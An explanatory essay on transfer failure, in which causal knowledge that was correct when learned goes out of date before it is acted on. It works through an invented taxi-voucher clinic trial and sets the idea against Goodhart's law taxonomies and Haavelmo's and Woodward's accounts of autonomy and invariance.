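# Transfer failure: how correct causal knowledge goes out of date before it is used

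## Causal models and the delay between learning and acting

A transfer failure happens when an agent correctly learns how one thing affects another but acts on that knowledge after the relationship has changed. The agent can be a person, an institution or a computer program. The term comes from *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis about why attempts to control an outcome go wrong. To follow the idea, a reader needs a way to write down causal relationships and some sense of how much time passes between finding a relationship and using it.

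### Observing and intervening

Symptoms and diseases occur together, so a doctor who sees one can expect the other. But however many patients she counts, she cannot learn from the counts alone whether removing the symptom would remove the disease. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, uses this example to distinguish standard statistical analysis from causal analysis. Standard methods estimate how often things occur together, and work well while conditions stay the same. Causal analysis predicts what happens when somebody changes the conditions, which requires assumptions about which relationships will still hold.

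Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. The notation distinguishes this from observation. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the distribution of $Y$ among the cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$, while $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the distribution $Y$ would have if somebody set $X$ to $x$ in every case.

Comparing people who join a programme with those who decline can give a very different result from comparing people randomly invited to join with those who were not. Jones, Molitor and Reif, in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, made both comparisons in one workforce. They recruited 4,834 employees of the University of Illinois and invited 3,300 of them, picked at random, to join a programme of health screenings, questionnaires and wellness classes. The other 1,534 could not take part. The two groups differed little, according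 to figures presented by The Incidental Economist, a health research blog. Invited employees went to the campus gym on 5.8 days a year and the others on 5.9, while 10.8% of the invited employees left their jobs, against 12% of the others. The differences within the invited group were much larger. Employees who joined went to the gym on 7.4 days a year and those who declined on 3.8, while 7.2% of those who joined left their jobs, against 15.4% of those who declined.

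Before the programme started, the joiners' medical spending was already $1,384 a year lower than that of the employees who stayed out. Adjusting for age, sex, race and salary did not remove the misleading differences, and neither did a fuller adjustment that could also use past health and exercise. Of the 42 outcomes that Jones and colleagues examined in the first year, the random invitation significantly affected two: more employees reported ever having had a health screening, and more believed that management cared about health and safety. An employer who bought the programme because of the gym figures would have been acting on a belief that was wrong from the start, not one that had gone out of date.

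Bareinboim et al. (2021) treat seeing, doing and imagining as separate levels of a hierarchy, with imagining at the top, and show how all three arise from a single structural causal model.

### The three parts of a causal model

A structural causal model (a causal model, for short) has one assignment for each variable. Apart from a change of letters, *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) gives it this form:

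$$X_j := f_j(\mathrm{PA}_j,\ U_j)$$

$\mathrm{PA}_j$, the "parents" of $X_j$, are the variables in the model that cause it directly. $U_j$ is a random component that stands for everything else that affects $X_j$. A probability distribution over the random components completes the model.

The sign := matters because an ordinary equation does not show which variable is the cause. If the severity of a symptom is $y = \beta x + u$, where $x$ is the severity of the disease, we can rearrange this to get $x = (y - u)/\beta$, and a careless reader might conclude that the symptom produces the disease. An assignment has a fixed direction, with the causes on the right and the effect on the left.

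Mateusz divides such a model into structure, function and randomness. The structure records which variables affect which, usually as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The function is the rule $f_j$ that determines a variable's value from its causes and its random component. The randomness is the distribution of the random components. This is roughly the order in which someone would fill in a model from scratch, since writing a variable's rule requires knowing its inputs.

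Of the three, structure may be the easiest to underestimate, because it looks like a sketch to be filled in with numbers later. Pearl points out that the real commitments lie in the arrows a modeller leaves out. Omitting an arrow asserts that one variable has no direct influence on another, while drawing one only allows for an influence, which the data may show to be close to zero.

Intervening now has an exact meaning. To work out the consequences of $do(X = x)$, one deletes the assignment for $X$, writes $X := x$ in its place and keeps every other assignment as it was. The arrows into $X$ disappear, because its former causes no longer have any say in its value, while the arrows out of $X$ remain. The average effect of a treatment that people either get (1) or do not get (0) is the difference between two such operations:

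$$E(Y \mid do(X = 1)) - E(Y \mid do(X = 0))$$

All of this depends on keeping the other assignments unchanged. Pearl calls functions that allow this "autonomous", meaning that each stays the same when another is changed. Autonomy is a form of invariance, and a relationship is invariant if it continues to hold across a stated range of changes. For autonomy, those changes are interventions inside the model. A function can therefore differ from one year to the next and still be autonomous in both years.

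### A trial of taxi vouchers

An invented example illustrates the three parts. A health authority wants more patients to attend a clinic, so it runs a one-year trial in which a coin toss decides who gets a taxi voucher. The voucher raises attendance by 25 percentage points among people without a car and has no effect among people with one, since they could get to the clinic anyway. In the trial year, 80% of the patients have no car.

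Let $V$ be 1 for a patient with a voucher and 0 otherwise, let $C$ be 1 for a patient without a car and 0 for a patient with one, and let $A$ be 1 if the patient attends. The model has three assignments:

- $V := U_V$, the coin toss.
- $C := U_C$, which equals 1 with probability 0.8.
- $A := 1$ if $U_A < b_C + 0.25 \times V \times C$, and 0 otherwise.

$U_A$ is a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. It stands for all the other things that decide whether somebody keeps an appointment: a shift at work, a sick child, a bad memory. The term $b_C$ is the share of patients who would attend without a voucher, which may well differ between people with and without cars. It drops out of the average effect, because it is there whether or not the authority hands out vouchers:

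$$0.8 \times 25 + 0.2 \times 0 = 20 \text{ percentage points}$$

In a group of 1,000 patients, 800 have no car, and the voucher brings in 200 more of them than would otherwise have come. The 200 patients with cars behave as before.

The structure of this model consists of two arrows, from voucher to attendance and from car ownership to attendance, and the claim that neither voucher nor car ownership affects the other. The function is the rule that yields 25 points without a car and none with one. The 80% belongs to the randomness because car ownership has no parents in this model. Its random component alone sets its value, and the distribution of that component is the share of patients with and without cars, even though households don't decide to buy cars at random. A modeller who added petrol prices and wages as causes of car ownership would move part of the 80% into the function and the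 rest into the randomness of variables further back. Where a change appears in a model therefore depends partly on how far back the modeller traced the causes.

The 20-point effect therefore depends on both the voucher and the people who received it. Car ownership is a background condition, a circumstance on which the size or existence of an effect depends. A voucher with an effect of 40 points on half of the patients and none on the rest would also have produced an average of 20, and so would one with an effect of 20 points on everybody. If the authority publishes only the average, a later reader cannot tell these cases apart, although they call for watching different things in the years that follow.

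In the invented trial, the ride produces the effect by stipulation, but a real trial gives reason for caution about the causal route as well. Melnikow, Paliescheskey and Stewart (1997), in *Effect of a transportation incentive on compliance with the first prenatal appointment*, randomly assigned 104 low-income women in Northern California to receive a taxi voucher, a coupon for a baby blanket or a plain appointment slip. In the voucher group, 82% kept the first appointment, about 22 points more than the average in the other two groups. Yet the women used only one of the 34 vouchers they were given. The trial was small, but its random assignment supports a causal arrow from voucher to attendance, and the rides themselves can hardly explain the effect. Perhaps the voucher reassured women that they could get there if other plans fell through, or perhaps it made the appointment feel more important.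 Anyone who wants to use the result later needs to know the route, because the effect depends on who lacks a ride only if it works through the rides.

The effects of transport schemes vary considerably. *Effect of interventions for non-emergent medical transportation* (Shekelle, Begashaw and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven studies and found lower odds of a missed appointment among patients who had help with transport (an odds ratio of 0.63, where 1 would mean no difference). The three controlled trials among them gave 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.14, so the trials alone do not rule out the possibility of no effect. One of these trials offered free rides to adults on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients with and without the offer missed the same share of appointments, 36.5%, and only a fifth of those with the offer took a ride. Differences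 in study design and chance may explain some of the variation in results, but we would also expect such variation if the effect of a free ride depends heavily on who gets the offer.

### From the trial to the rollout

The authority cares about attendance, but what it sees is the clinic's appointment records. Mateusz keeps these apart with a short chain:

$$I \rightarrow T \rightarrow M$$

The agent intervenes on the variable $I$, here the voucher, to change the target $T$, here attendance, and learns about $T$ through the measure $M$, here the records. The agent relies on two causal links, one from $I$ to $T$ and one from $T$ to $M$. If the receptionists started to log telephone consultations as visits, recorded attendance would rise even though no more patients had come in. For most purposes the link from $I$ to $T$ matters more, and in the voucher example the records are accurate.

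The chain has no dates on it, and it needs two. Learning time is when the agent establishes the relationship. Intervention time is when somebody acts on it. For the voucher scheme the timeline runs like this:

trial (learning time) → analysis, publication, budget, contracts → rollout (intervention time)

In medicine, the delay between publishing a finding and using it is often long. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* examines the work by Balas and Boren behind the often-repeated figure of 17 years for research to reach practice. That figure averages earlier studies that measured different things. In their own analysis of nine clinical areas, Balas and Boren found that use of a landmark finding grew by about 3.2% a year, which put 50% use at 15.6 years after publication. The evidence took 6.3 of those years to reach reviews, papers and textbooks, and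 another 9.3 to reach half of practice. Later work by Khan and colleagues on five cancer-control practices, summarised in *So what?*, found delays of between 13 years (for doctors' advice to quit smoking) and 21 years (for mammography).

No single estimate of the delay between a result and its wide use deserves much weight. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found few of them comparable, because they used different start and end points. A voucher scheme might spread faster, since it needs no new drug and no retraining of doctors. Still, a delay of several years is not unusual, and in that time people buy cars, move house and change jobs.

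Mateusz openly simplifies by treating learning time and intervention time as two separate points. An authority that kept a randomly chosen group without vouchers after the rollout would go on learning while it acted, and could notice a shrinking effect within months. Mateusz also assumes that the agent learns only by watching, whereas the health authority ran an experiment. The voucher case is therefore cleaner for studying delay, because the coin toss rules out the mistake that someone could make with the gym figures, which is to confuse observing with intervening. If the scheme later disappoints, that confusion can't be the reason.

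At rollout, the authority knows this much:

| Part of the model | Learning time | Intervention time |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Voucher and car ownership each affect attendance | Assumed unchanged |
| Function | 25 points without a car, 0 with one | Assumed unchanged |
| Randomness | 80% have no car | Assumed unchanged |
| Average effect | 20 points, from the trial | 20 points, if all of the above holds |

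Part of what the right-hand column assumes is that the system is causally stationary. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) describes a system as causally stationary when its qualitative cause-and-effect relationships do not change over time, so that each variable keeps the same direct causes. This fixes the structure, but the other two rows can still change. Every arrow in the voucher model could remain correct until the rollout while the benefit of a ride, or the share of patients who need one, changed. The authority doesn't need everything to stay the same, however. A change in the colour of the taxis, for example, presumably wouldn't make the trial worthless. What must stay the same for the authority to get the 20 points when it rolls the scheme out?

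## What a transfer failure is, and what it is not

The authority gets its 20 points as long as the share of patients without a car, multiplied by the benefit of a voucher to them, stays the same. If that product changes between the trial and the rollout, the authority has a transfer failure. Much else can change without affecting the gain. If a flu season lowered everybody's attendance by five points, fewer patients would come, but the vouchers would still bring in an extra 200 per 1,000. Mateusz makes the same point about random noise that adds to the outcome. An agent who misjudges such noise predicts the outcome badly but still picks the right intervention.

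### Three ways for a causal model to fail

Mateusz, who is probably the researcher Mateusz Bagiński, published the typology that contains the term on the online forum LessWrong in March 2025. The ideas in it come from Justin Shovelain, a co-founder of Convergence. The typology distinguishes three reasons why an agent may end up acting on a wrong causal model:

- In a learning failure, the model was already wrong when the agent learned it.
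- In a transfer failure, the model was right when the agent learned it but out of date by the time the agent acted. The environment may have changed, or some process may have worked against the agent.
- In a non-interference failure, the model would have been right at intervention time if the agent had left things alone. The agent's own act disturbed the relationship through a path that was missing from the model.

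The name "non-interference failure" takes some getting used to, because the agent does interfere. What fails is the assumption that it would not.

Each of these can affect the structure, the function or the randomness of the model, which makes nine combinations. The voucher scheme can supply an example of every one:

| | Learning failure | Transfer failure | Non-interference failure |
|---|---|---|---|
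| Structure | The authority ran no trial and mistook the good attendance of taxi users for an effect of taxis | Appointments have moved to the telephone | The vouchers bring such crowds that the clinic moves appointments to the telephone |
| Function | Clerks miscounted visits during the trial, and the benefit without a car was 10 points, not 25 | Taxis have become unreliable | Taxi firms raise their fares in response to the scheme |
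| Randomness | The authority recruited patients at a bus stop, so 80% was never the share without a car in the town | Many households have bought cars | The free rides attract car owners from other clinics |

Nearly all of Mateusz's examples are learning failures. Drug developers targeted the amyloid plaques of Alzheimer's disease, which may be only a symptom (structure). Official advice to keep small children away from allergens had the opposite of the intended effect (function). Planners prepare too little for extreme accidents because they underestimate how often these occur (randomness). None of these examples involves a correct belief going out of date, so the transfer column needs a separate example.

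### The voucher scheme some years later

Suppose the authority rolls the scheme out six years after the trial, with the same voucher in the same town.

In one version of events, wages have risen and only 20% of the patients still have no car. The voucher does as much as ever for each of them, but there are fewer of them:

$$0.2 \times 25 + 0.8 \times 0 = 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

Of 1,000 patients, 200 have no car, and the vouchers bring in 50 of these who would otherwise have stayed away. The authority expected the vouchers to bring in 200 extra patients. The structure and the function of its model are still correct, and only the randomness has changed.

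In another version, 80% of the patients still have no car, but taxis have become unreliable. The voucher now raises attendance among people without a car by 10 points instead of 25. This is a change in the function:

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8 \text{ percentage points}$$

In a third, the clinic now holds its appointments by telephone. Neither a voucher nor a car affects whether a patient picks up the phone, so both arrows into attendance disappear and the effect of the voucher is 0. Total attendance may well rise, because a phone appointment is easier to keep than a visit. An authority that tracked only the total would then wrongly credit the vouchers with the increase.

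Both changes can also happen at once. If only 20% have no car and the benefit to them has fallen to 10 points, the effect is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ points, and the authority has lost 18. There is no single correct way to divide this loss between the cars and the taxis. If we count the cars first, they account for 15 points (from 20 to 5) and the taxis for 3. If we count the taxis first, they account for 12 (from 20 to 8) and the cars for 6. The order therefore determines which change appears to be the main cause.

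As with car ownership, which row applies also depends on which causes the modeller included. If taxi reliability were a variable with its own random component, its decline would count as a change in randomness. A benefit that shrinks to zero is indistinguishable from a missing arrow. The rows therefore work best as a list of places to look.

A transfer failure does not always make the decision wrong. Suppose each voucher costs the authority £10, whether or not the patient uses it, so vouchers for 1,000 patients cost £10,000. If the vouchers work as well as they did in the trial, that is £50 for each additional patient who attends. The figure rises to £125 if taxis have become unreliable and to £200 if only 20% of patients have no car. An authority willing to pay up to £150 would still have gone ahead at £125, but not at £200. Mateusz uses the term "Goodhart failure" only where the agent,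 on seeing the result, realises that it should have intervened differently. By that standard, only the £200 case is a Goodhart failure, although the authority's causal model is out of date in both cases.

### Before the act or because of it

Suppose a ride to the clinic cost £10 in the trial year, the value of the voucher, and taxi firms then raise the fare to £20. A patient with a voucher now pays £10, which is what a patient without one paid in the trial year. So attendance with vouchers can hardly be higher than it was without them in the trial year.

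If the firms raised the fare a year before the rollout because fuel had become more expensive, the authority has a transfer failure, because its model was out of date before it handed out the first voucher. If they raised the fare because thousands of patients had vouchers, the failure is one of non-interference, since the model would still have been right if the authority had done nothing. The fare and attendance among the patients with vouchers are the same in both cases.

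A failure is a transfer failure if the relationship would have changed even without the agent's act, and a non-interference failure if it would not. Timing is usually enough to tell which it is, since a change that came before the act normally can't be a result of it, but there are exceptions. The firms might read about the scheme in the local paper and raise their fares a month before it starts. They would not have done so without the scheme, so it seems best to count the announcement as the beginning of the act, and the higher fares as a non-interference failure. In a scheme that runs for years, a change can also come after the authority began to act without being a result of the scheme. Households may buy cars in the third year, for example, for reasons of their own. Each year's vouchers are then a new intervention based on an ageing model, and the authority has a transfer failure in year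 three that it did not have in year one.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives an example in which the agent's own action clearly causes the problem. A planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many in one area that they slow the wind. The measurements from the empty site were correct, and the first windmill may perform as predicted. If a competitor had built a wind farm upwind after the planner took the measurements but before the planner built, this would be a transfer failure instead.

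Manheim and Garrabrant say that this kind of collapse requires no uncertainty and no incorrect understanding of the relationships, but Mateusz attributes every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of causal relationships. Most of this disagreement comes from their definitions. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship under optimisation, which happens at the windy site whether or not the planner predicted it. Mateusz cares about decisions that the agent would take back, and a planner whose model included the slowing of the wind would have built fewer windmills and had nothing to regret.

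As Mateusz acknowledges, intervening on a variable in a correct causal diagram cannot, strictly speaking, break the diagram. If a relationship seems to break, the diagram left something out, in this case the number of windmills upwind. One could therefore classify every non-interference failure as a learning failure, because the omission was made during learning. The separate category is still useful because even careful measurement at an empty site could not have shown the planner how much fifty windmills slow the wind.

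A harder case is a drug that stops working because its use in earlier patients favoured resistant germs. A single doctor accounts for a tiny fraction of that use. Resistance would have developed whatever she prescribed, so for her the drug's failure is a transfer failure. For the medical profession as a whole, it is a non-interference failure, because the profession's own prescriptions caused it. Which description applies depends on who counts as the agent. I don't think this makes the distinction arbitrary, because the two agents also have different options. The doctor can test for resistance before she prescribes, while the profession can also slow resistance down by prescribing less. A large hospital falls in between and would have to estimate how much its own prescribing contributed to the resistance.

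### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The typology is an attempt to explain Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In his original version, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote, a pattern that somebody has noticed in data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) begins with the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

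Neither wording covers drift. Households that buy cars between the trial and the rollout are not reacting to pressure from the authority, and the voucher's effect would have shrunk even if nobody had thought of using it. Transfer failures therefore overlap with Goodhart's law but are not a special case of it. Mateusz's notion of a Goodhart failure is broader than the law, since it includes any decision that goes wrong because the agent's causal model does not fit the situation.

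Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argued that the law lumps together at least four mechanisms, and illustrated them with height and basketball. In each, someone uses a proxy, a thing that is easy to observe, in place of the goal. Mateusz later assigned each of the four a place in the new typology:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Basketball example | Where Mateusz puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high value of the proxy partly reflects things other than the goal | A random seven-foot person is probably a worse player than the best player, who is 6′3″ | Structure: the intervention also affects the measure directly |
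| Causal | Proxy and goal go together, but changing the proxy does not change the goal | Somebody practises basketball in order to grow taller | Structure |
| Extremal | The relationship does not hold at extreme values | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk | Function |
| Adversarial | Others with different goals exploit the proxy | Aspiring professionals lie about their height | The environment differs between learning time and intervention time |

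For three of the kinds, the last column gives the part of the model that is wrong, but for the adversarial kind it gives the reason why the model is wrong, which is transfer failure. To see which of the four can be transfer failures, we need the reason for each.

In the regressional kind, nothing changes over time. Suppose a test score is the sum of skill and luck, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. People who score 10 points above the mean are then, on average, only 5 points above the mean in skill. This was true when the selectors studied the test and is still true when they select. Selectors who expect 10 points have a learning failure, and those who expect 5 have no failure. For a similar reason, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether this kind belongs under Goodhart's law. Height was an imperfect guide to basketball ability before anyone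 selected for it, and it does not become a worse one among the very tall. Garrabrant considers the regressional kind by far the most benign, since choosing the highest score is still the best policy. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that optimising the measure can harm the goal if the gap between the two has a long-tailed distribution, so that very large discrepancies are not especially rare.

Extremal failures are usually learning failures as well. Suppose the authority found that a £10 voucher adds 25 points among people without a car and concluded that a £40 voucher would add 100. That conclusion would be wrong the day after the trial, before anything in the town had changed. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of extremal failure. In one, the agent has learned a simple approximation that works only within the range it observed. In the other, the underlying process differs beyond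 some boundary, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. An agent crosses that boundary by going higher, so the error doesn't depend on time passing.

"Causal Goodhart" means different things in different texts. In Garrabrant's original post, it meant confusing correlation with causation, which is a learning failure. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, likewise conclude that a learner who ignores the causal structure behind the data can end up optimising a proxy that has diverged from the goal. In Garrabrant's paper with Manheim, however, causal Goodhart is a collapse that the regulator's own action causes. The windmills are an example, and they belong under non-interference failure. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (Manheim, 2018) excludes mistaken causal structures from causal Goodhart and treats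 them as a route to regressional or extremal failures. Readers have to check which meaning a writer intends, though neither is a transfer failure.

This leaves the adversarial kind, which Garrabrant considers the main mechanism behind the original law. Mateusz seems to classify it too quickly. By Garrabrant's definition, the agent's own use of the proxy gives adversaries a reason to exploit it. If scouts start to select on height this year and players start to lie about it in response, the scouts have a non-interference failure. If players started lying after the scouts had collected their data, because other teams had begun to select on height, the scouts have a transfer failure. If the players were already lying when the scouts collected the data, the records were wrong from the start and the scouts have a learning failure.

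The critic of Garrabrant's taxonomy had a related complaint, that "adversarial" was too broad a category to be very useful. The critic later accepted the category but still found it extremely broad compared with the others and wanted it subdivided. The suggested subdivisions cover ways that someone who delegates a task can get the incentives wrong. A reward may be highest for something nobody wanted. It may also be sound overall but have bad effects locally, as when a tax that jumps from 10% to 15% of income at some threshold discourages people just below it from earning a little more. Or people may falsify what they report, like executives who inflate earnings because their bonuses depend on them. Manheim replied that the joint paper had already described the adversarial kind as less clear than the rest. He added that failures involving several agents are the same as the single-agent kinds,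 but caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

The complaint is justified for the study of transfer failures, because the word "adversarial" identifies who caused a change but not when, or in response to what. Manheim and Garrabrant draw a useful distinction between cases in which others exploit the regulator's choice of metric and "cobra effects", in which the regulator's own incentive produces the unwanted behaviour. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes. Without the bounty nobody would have bred them, so this is a non-interference failure. The same question of timing arises in what economists call the Lucas critique, which concerns how people adjust to a government's policy. Adversaries produce transfer failures only if they would have adapted whatever this particular agent did.

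### When the kind of failure matters

Mateusz sees little point in separating a model that was wrong from the start from one that was right and then went out of date, because the agent needs a model that is right when it acts, and neither is. This is correct for an agent who acts once and can check nothing beforehand. An effect of 5 points is equally disappointing whether the trial was bad or the town has changed. But Mateusz also mentions that the reason for a failure may matter when looking for remedies, and the two kinds of failure need very different ones.

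Suppose the authority finds an effect of 5 points after the rollout. If the cause is a learning failure, the authority needs a better method, and more data of the same kind may not help. An employer who compared the gym visits of wellness-programme members and non-members in ten times as many workplaces would only get a more precise estimate of the same misleading difference. If the cause is a transfer failure, the method was sound, and repeating the same trial today would give the correct answer.

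Part of the old result may also still be useful. If only the share of patients without a car has changed, the voucher still adds 25 points for those patients. The authority could send vouchers only to these 200 patients, at a cost of £2,000, and bring in the same 50 additional patients. That is £40 per additional patient, less than the £50 the authority originally expected to pay. If it took the disappointing result as proof of a bad trial, it would discard the 25-point estimate it needs to plan this.

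Repeating the trial just before the rollout guards well against transfer failure but poorly against non-interference failure. A hundred vouchers are too few to raise taxi fares, so a small trial would show the full 20 points again, and fares would rise only once the whole town had vouchers. Keeping a random group of patients without vouchers after the rollout would reveal that more people had bought cars, because the difference between the groups would shrink. But this control group can mislead if the scheme itself pushes the fare up to £20, because the patients without vouchers have to pay the higher fare too. Some of them may stop coming, and the vouchers would then seem to work even though the patients who hold them attend no more often than they would have without the scheme. To discover this, the authority would have to compare whole towns with and without the scheme, or extend it in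 stages and watch the fares.

Different transfer failures also need different remedies. Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret from adversaries of ordinary intelligence, for instance by not telling employees which metrics their employer uses to evaluate them. Secrecy doesn't help when knowledge is out of date because households have bought cars. A new survey of car ownership would solve that problem, but a new survey of an opponent's behaviour may be out of date as soon as the opponent adapts.

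To choose among these remedies, the authority has to know which failure it has, and it can't work that out from the 5 points alone. It needs evidence from both dates. If the trial recorded who had a car, the authority can compare the effect among people without one then and now, and check whether their share has fallen. If the trial recorded only the average effect, the authority may be unable to distinguish a flawed trial from a changed town.

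## Was the expired relationship ever correct?

Telling a flawed trial from a changed town is worth the trouble only if the two really differ. One argument holds that they don't, because a changed town merely exposes a flaw that the model had all along. It has four steps:

1. Whenever an effect changes, something has caused the change. If a voucher now adds 10 points among people without a car instead of 25, the cause is that taxis have become unreliable.
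2. A modeller can add this cause to the model as a variable.
3. The enlarged model gives 25 points for the trial year and 10 for the rollout, so it is right at both times.
4. The original model therefore left out something it needed. It was incomplete when the authority learned it, which makes this a learning failure.

If the argument is sound, a transfer failure is just a learning failure that goes unnoticed for a few years. Mateusz comes close to making this argument by remarking that a causal diagram that seems to break must have left something out. The remark is about the agent's own interference, but the same reasoning would apply to cars, taxis and anything else that changes.

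It is hard to deny that changes have causes. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), a founding text of statistical economics, Haavelmo starts by assuming that causal factors influence whatever an economist wants to explain. He calls this assumption deeply rooted in the way we reason. Difficulties arise when the modeller tries to add the cause to the model.

### A condition that never varied

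Taxi reliability is easy to add to the relationship once taxis have become unreliable. Suppose that in the trial year every taxi came on time. Let $r$ be the share of taxis that arrive on time and $g(r)$ the benefit of a voucher, in percentage points, to a patient without a car. The trial establishes only that $g(1) = 25$. The benefit could be 25 whatever the value of $r$, it could be $25r$, or it could vanish as soon as one taxi in ten is late. All three rules fit the trial, but if only 40% of taxis arrive on time at the rollout, they give benefits of 25, 10 and 0 points. A larger trial would not have shown which rule is correct, because $r$ would have been 1 for every additional patient too.

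Haavelmo distinguishes a factor's potential influence from its factual influence. Its potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor moved by a given amount and the others stayed the same. Its factual influence is the part of the variation in a particular set of data that comes from variation in the factor. One way to measure factual influence, he suggests, is to replace the factor with the best-fitting constant and see how much accuracy is lost. Taxi reliability was already constant in the trial, so replacing it loses no accuracy and its factual influence is zero, however large its potential influence may be.

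Haavelmo saw no limit to the number of factors with a potential influence on an outcome. The hope for simple laws in economics depends on only a few of them having much factual influence. In the worst case he imagined, many factors could each have a large effect, but each stays almost still most of the time and occasionally moves a lot. No short list of causes would then work for long. He thought economic research had mostly avoided this case. More often, he found that the data looked simpler than the theory, which led researchers to discard factors that would have explained a later break in the relationship. An analyst who drops a variable because it makes no difference in the data is following ordinary good practice, but may be setting up a transfer failure.

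The list of candidate conditions is also endless. The benefit of a ride might depend on whether the clinic still sees patients who arrive late, whether people have a phone to book with, or how safe it is to wait outside. Some conditions don't exist yet when the relationship is learned. If the clinic later moves its appointments to a video service that nobody had built in the trial year, no trial that year could have recorded its use. A modeller could add a catch-all variable for everything else that might matter, but without known values or a known rule, it would not change any prediction.

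A defender of the argument from incompleteness can fairly reply that all this concerns what people could have known. The enlarged model was true in the trial year even if nobody could have found it, and a smaller model was incomplete whether or not anyone could have completed it. The argument then depends on its last step, which infers that a model is wrong because it is incomplete.

### Whether incomplete means wrong

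"A voucher adds 25 points here" can be a claim about the moment when someone makes it, just as "the shop is open" is. A visitor who finds the shop open at noon is correct to say so, even though it is shut at midnight. A description that included the opening hours would be right both times, but leaving them out doesn't make the visitor wrong at noon.

Either the authority believed that vouchers add 25 points at all times, which was false from the start, or it believed that they do so in the conditions of the trial year, which is still true. In neither case has a correct belief become false. But neither belief is enough to act on. To roll the scheme out, the authority must also believe that the town is still in the condition it was in during the trial. That was true when the trial ended but false six years later, and the authority could not have learned this from the trial data, however carefully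 it analysed them. A transfer failure happens when this belief goes out of date.

The enlarged model is right at two dates but may be wrong at others. How much a late taxi matters depends on whether the clinic sees latecomers. If the clinic starts turning them away, unreliable taxis will do more damage than before, and the enlarged model will need another variable. By the argument's own standard, it too was a learning failure. A model could also fit both dates without containing the cause of the change, simply by using the calendar year as a variable and giving 25 points before some date and 10 after it.

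If a causal model counts as correct only when it will never need another variable, probably nobody has ever had a correct one. "Learning failure" would then cover both the employer who trusted the gym figures and the authority that tossed a coin, although the two cases need different remedies.

### Correct within a range

A weaker standard has to explain how a relationship can be correct without holding everywhere. Haavelmo gives the example of a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver could measure the top speed at each position of the gas pedal and obtain a very accurate relationship, good enough for driving at any required speed. It might break down as soon as any working part of the car changed. Haavelmo describes such a relationship as having little autonomy, rather than as false, because it depends on many other relationships holding at the same time. He took the term from his teacher Ragnar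 Frisch. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have a great deal of autonomy with respect to the car, since they describe how some parts work whatever happens in others.

Haavelmo's definition makes autonomy a matter of degree. A relationship is more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of the structures that the economy might conceivably have. He simply assumes that this share can be measured. The definition therefore works best for comparing two relationships when one holds in every structure where the other does, and in some where the other doesn't.

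The voucher trial contains roughly such a pair. The 20-point average combines the benefit to people without a car with their share of the patients, and Haavelmo calls a relationship derived from others in this way "confluent". The average changes if either the benefit or the share changes, unless both change and the effects cancel out. The 25-point benefit stays the same however car ownership changes. One participant in the discussions printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* made the related point that a parameter, rather than the expected value of the outcome, may carry over from an old economic regime to a new one.

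Whether the voucher effect lasted six years is weak evidence of its autonomy, because how long a relationship lasts also depends on which changes happen to occur. A fragile relationship can last for decades if nothing disturbs it, and even a robust one can fail in its first year if the one change it cannot withstand occurs.

The philosopher James Woodward developed a similar idea, which he called invariance. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) considers an equation that relates a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives. The equation may hold for modest changes in both. It will not hold if somebody heats the plant to 1,000 °C, but a gardener who never thought of this can still understand how watering affects growth. For Woodward, a relationship can be causal and explanatory as long as it continues to hold under some, but not necessarily all, interventions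 on its variables.

This standard still excludes real mistakes. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, discusses a barometer whose reading falls before storms because low air pressure causes both. The association holds through many changes in the surroundings. But if someone chose the reading with a random number generator and nailed the needle there, the association would disappear, even on the day the observer learned it.

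We can separate learning failures from transfer failures by asking whether the relationship would have held if somebody had intervened at learning time, without asking whether the model was complete. The barometer relationship would not have held. Neither would the one in the gym figures, since randomly invited employees went to the gym no more often than the rest. The voucher relationship did hold, because the trial was itself such an intervention.

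Woodward also answers the suggestion that a correct generalisation must contain its own limits. Physicists expect general relativity to break down at distances below the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. If it fails only there, adding "above the Planck length" would give a law without exceptions. But that law would explain the bending of starlight no better than before, because the added words don't describe what happens at smaller distances. Similarly, "a voucher adds 25 points while taxis are reliable" is harder to refute than the unqualified claim, but it doesn't imply that the benefit falls to 10 points when they are unreliable. Only a rule such as $g(r) = 25r$ would be a real improvement. Woodward therefore prefers to state the range separately from the relationship, and accepts that the range will often be vague. For example, nineteenth-century physicists used Maxwell's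 equations of electromagnetism successfully without knowing where they fail.

On Woodward's account, such users do need to know that the case in front of them falls within the range. That is easy enough for a physicist with an ordinary electrical circuit, but it is the central difficulty for an authority using a six-year-old trial. The account explains how the trial result could have been correct, but it does not justify relying on that result later.

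### Changing one mechanism at a time

An outdated model is easier to fix if we can replace only the affected part. Pearl builds this into the idea of an intervention, where deleting one assignment must leave the others unchanged. Woodward has a similar condition for systems of linear equations, called coefficient invariance, which says that it should be possible to change each coefficient without changing any other.

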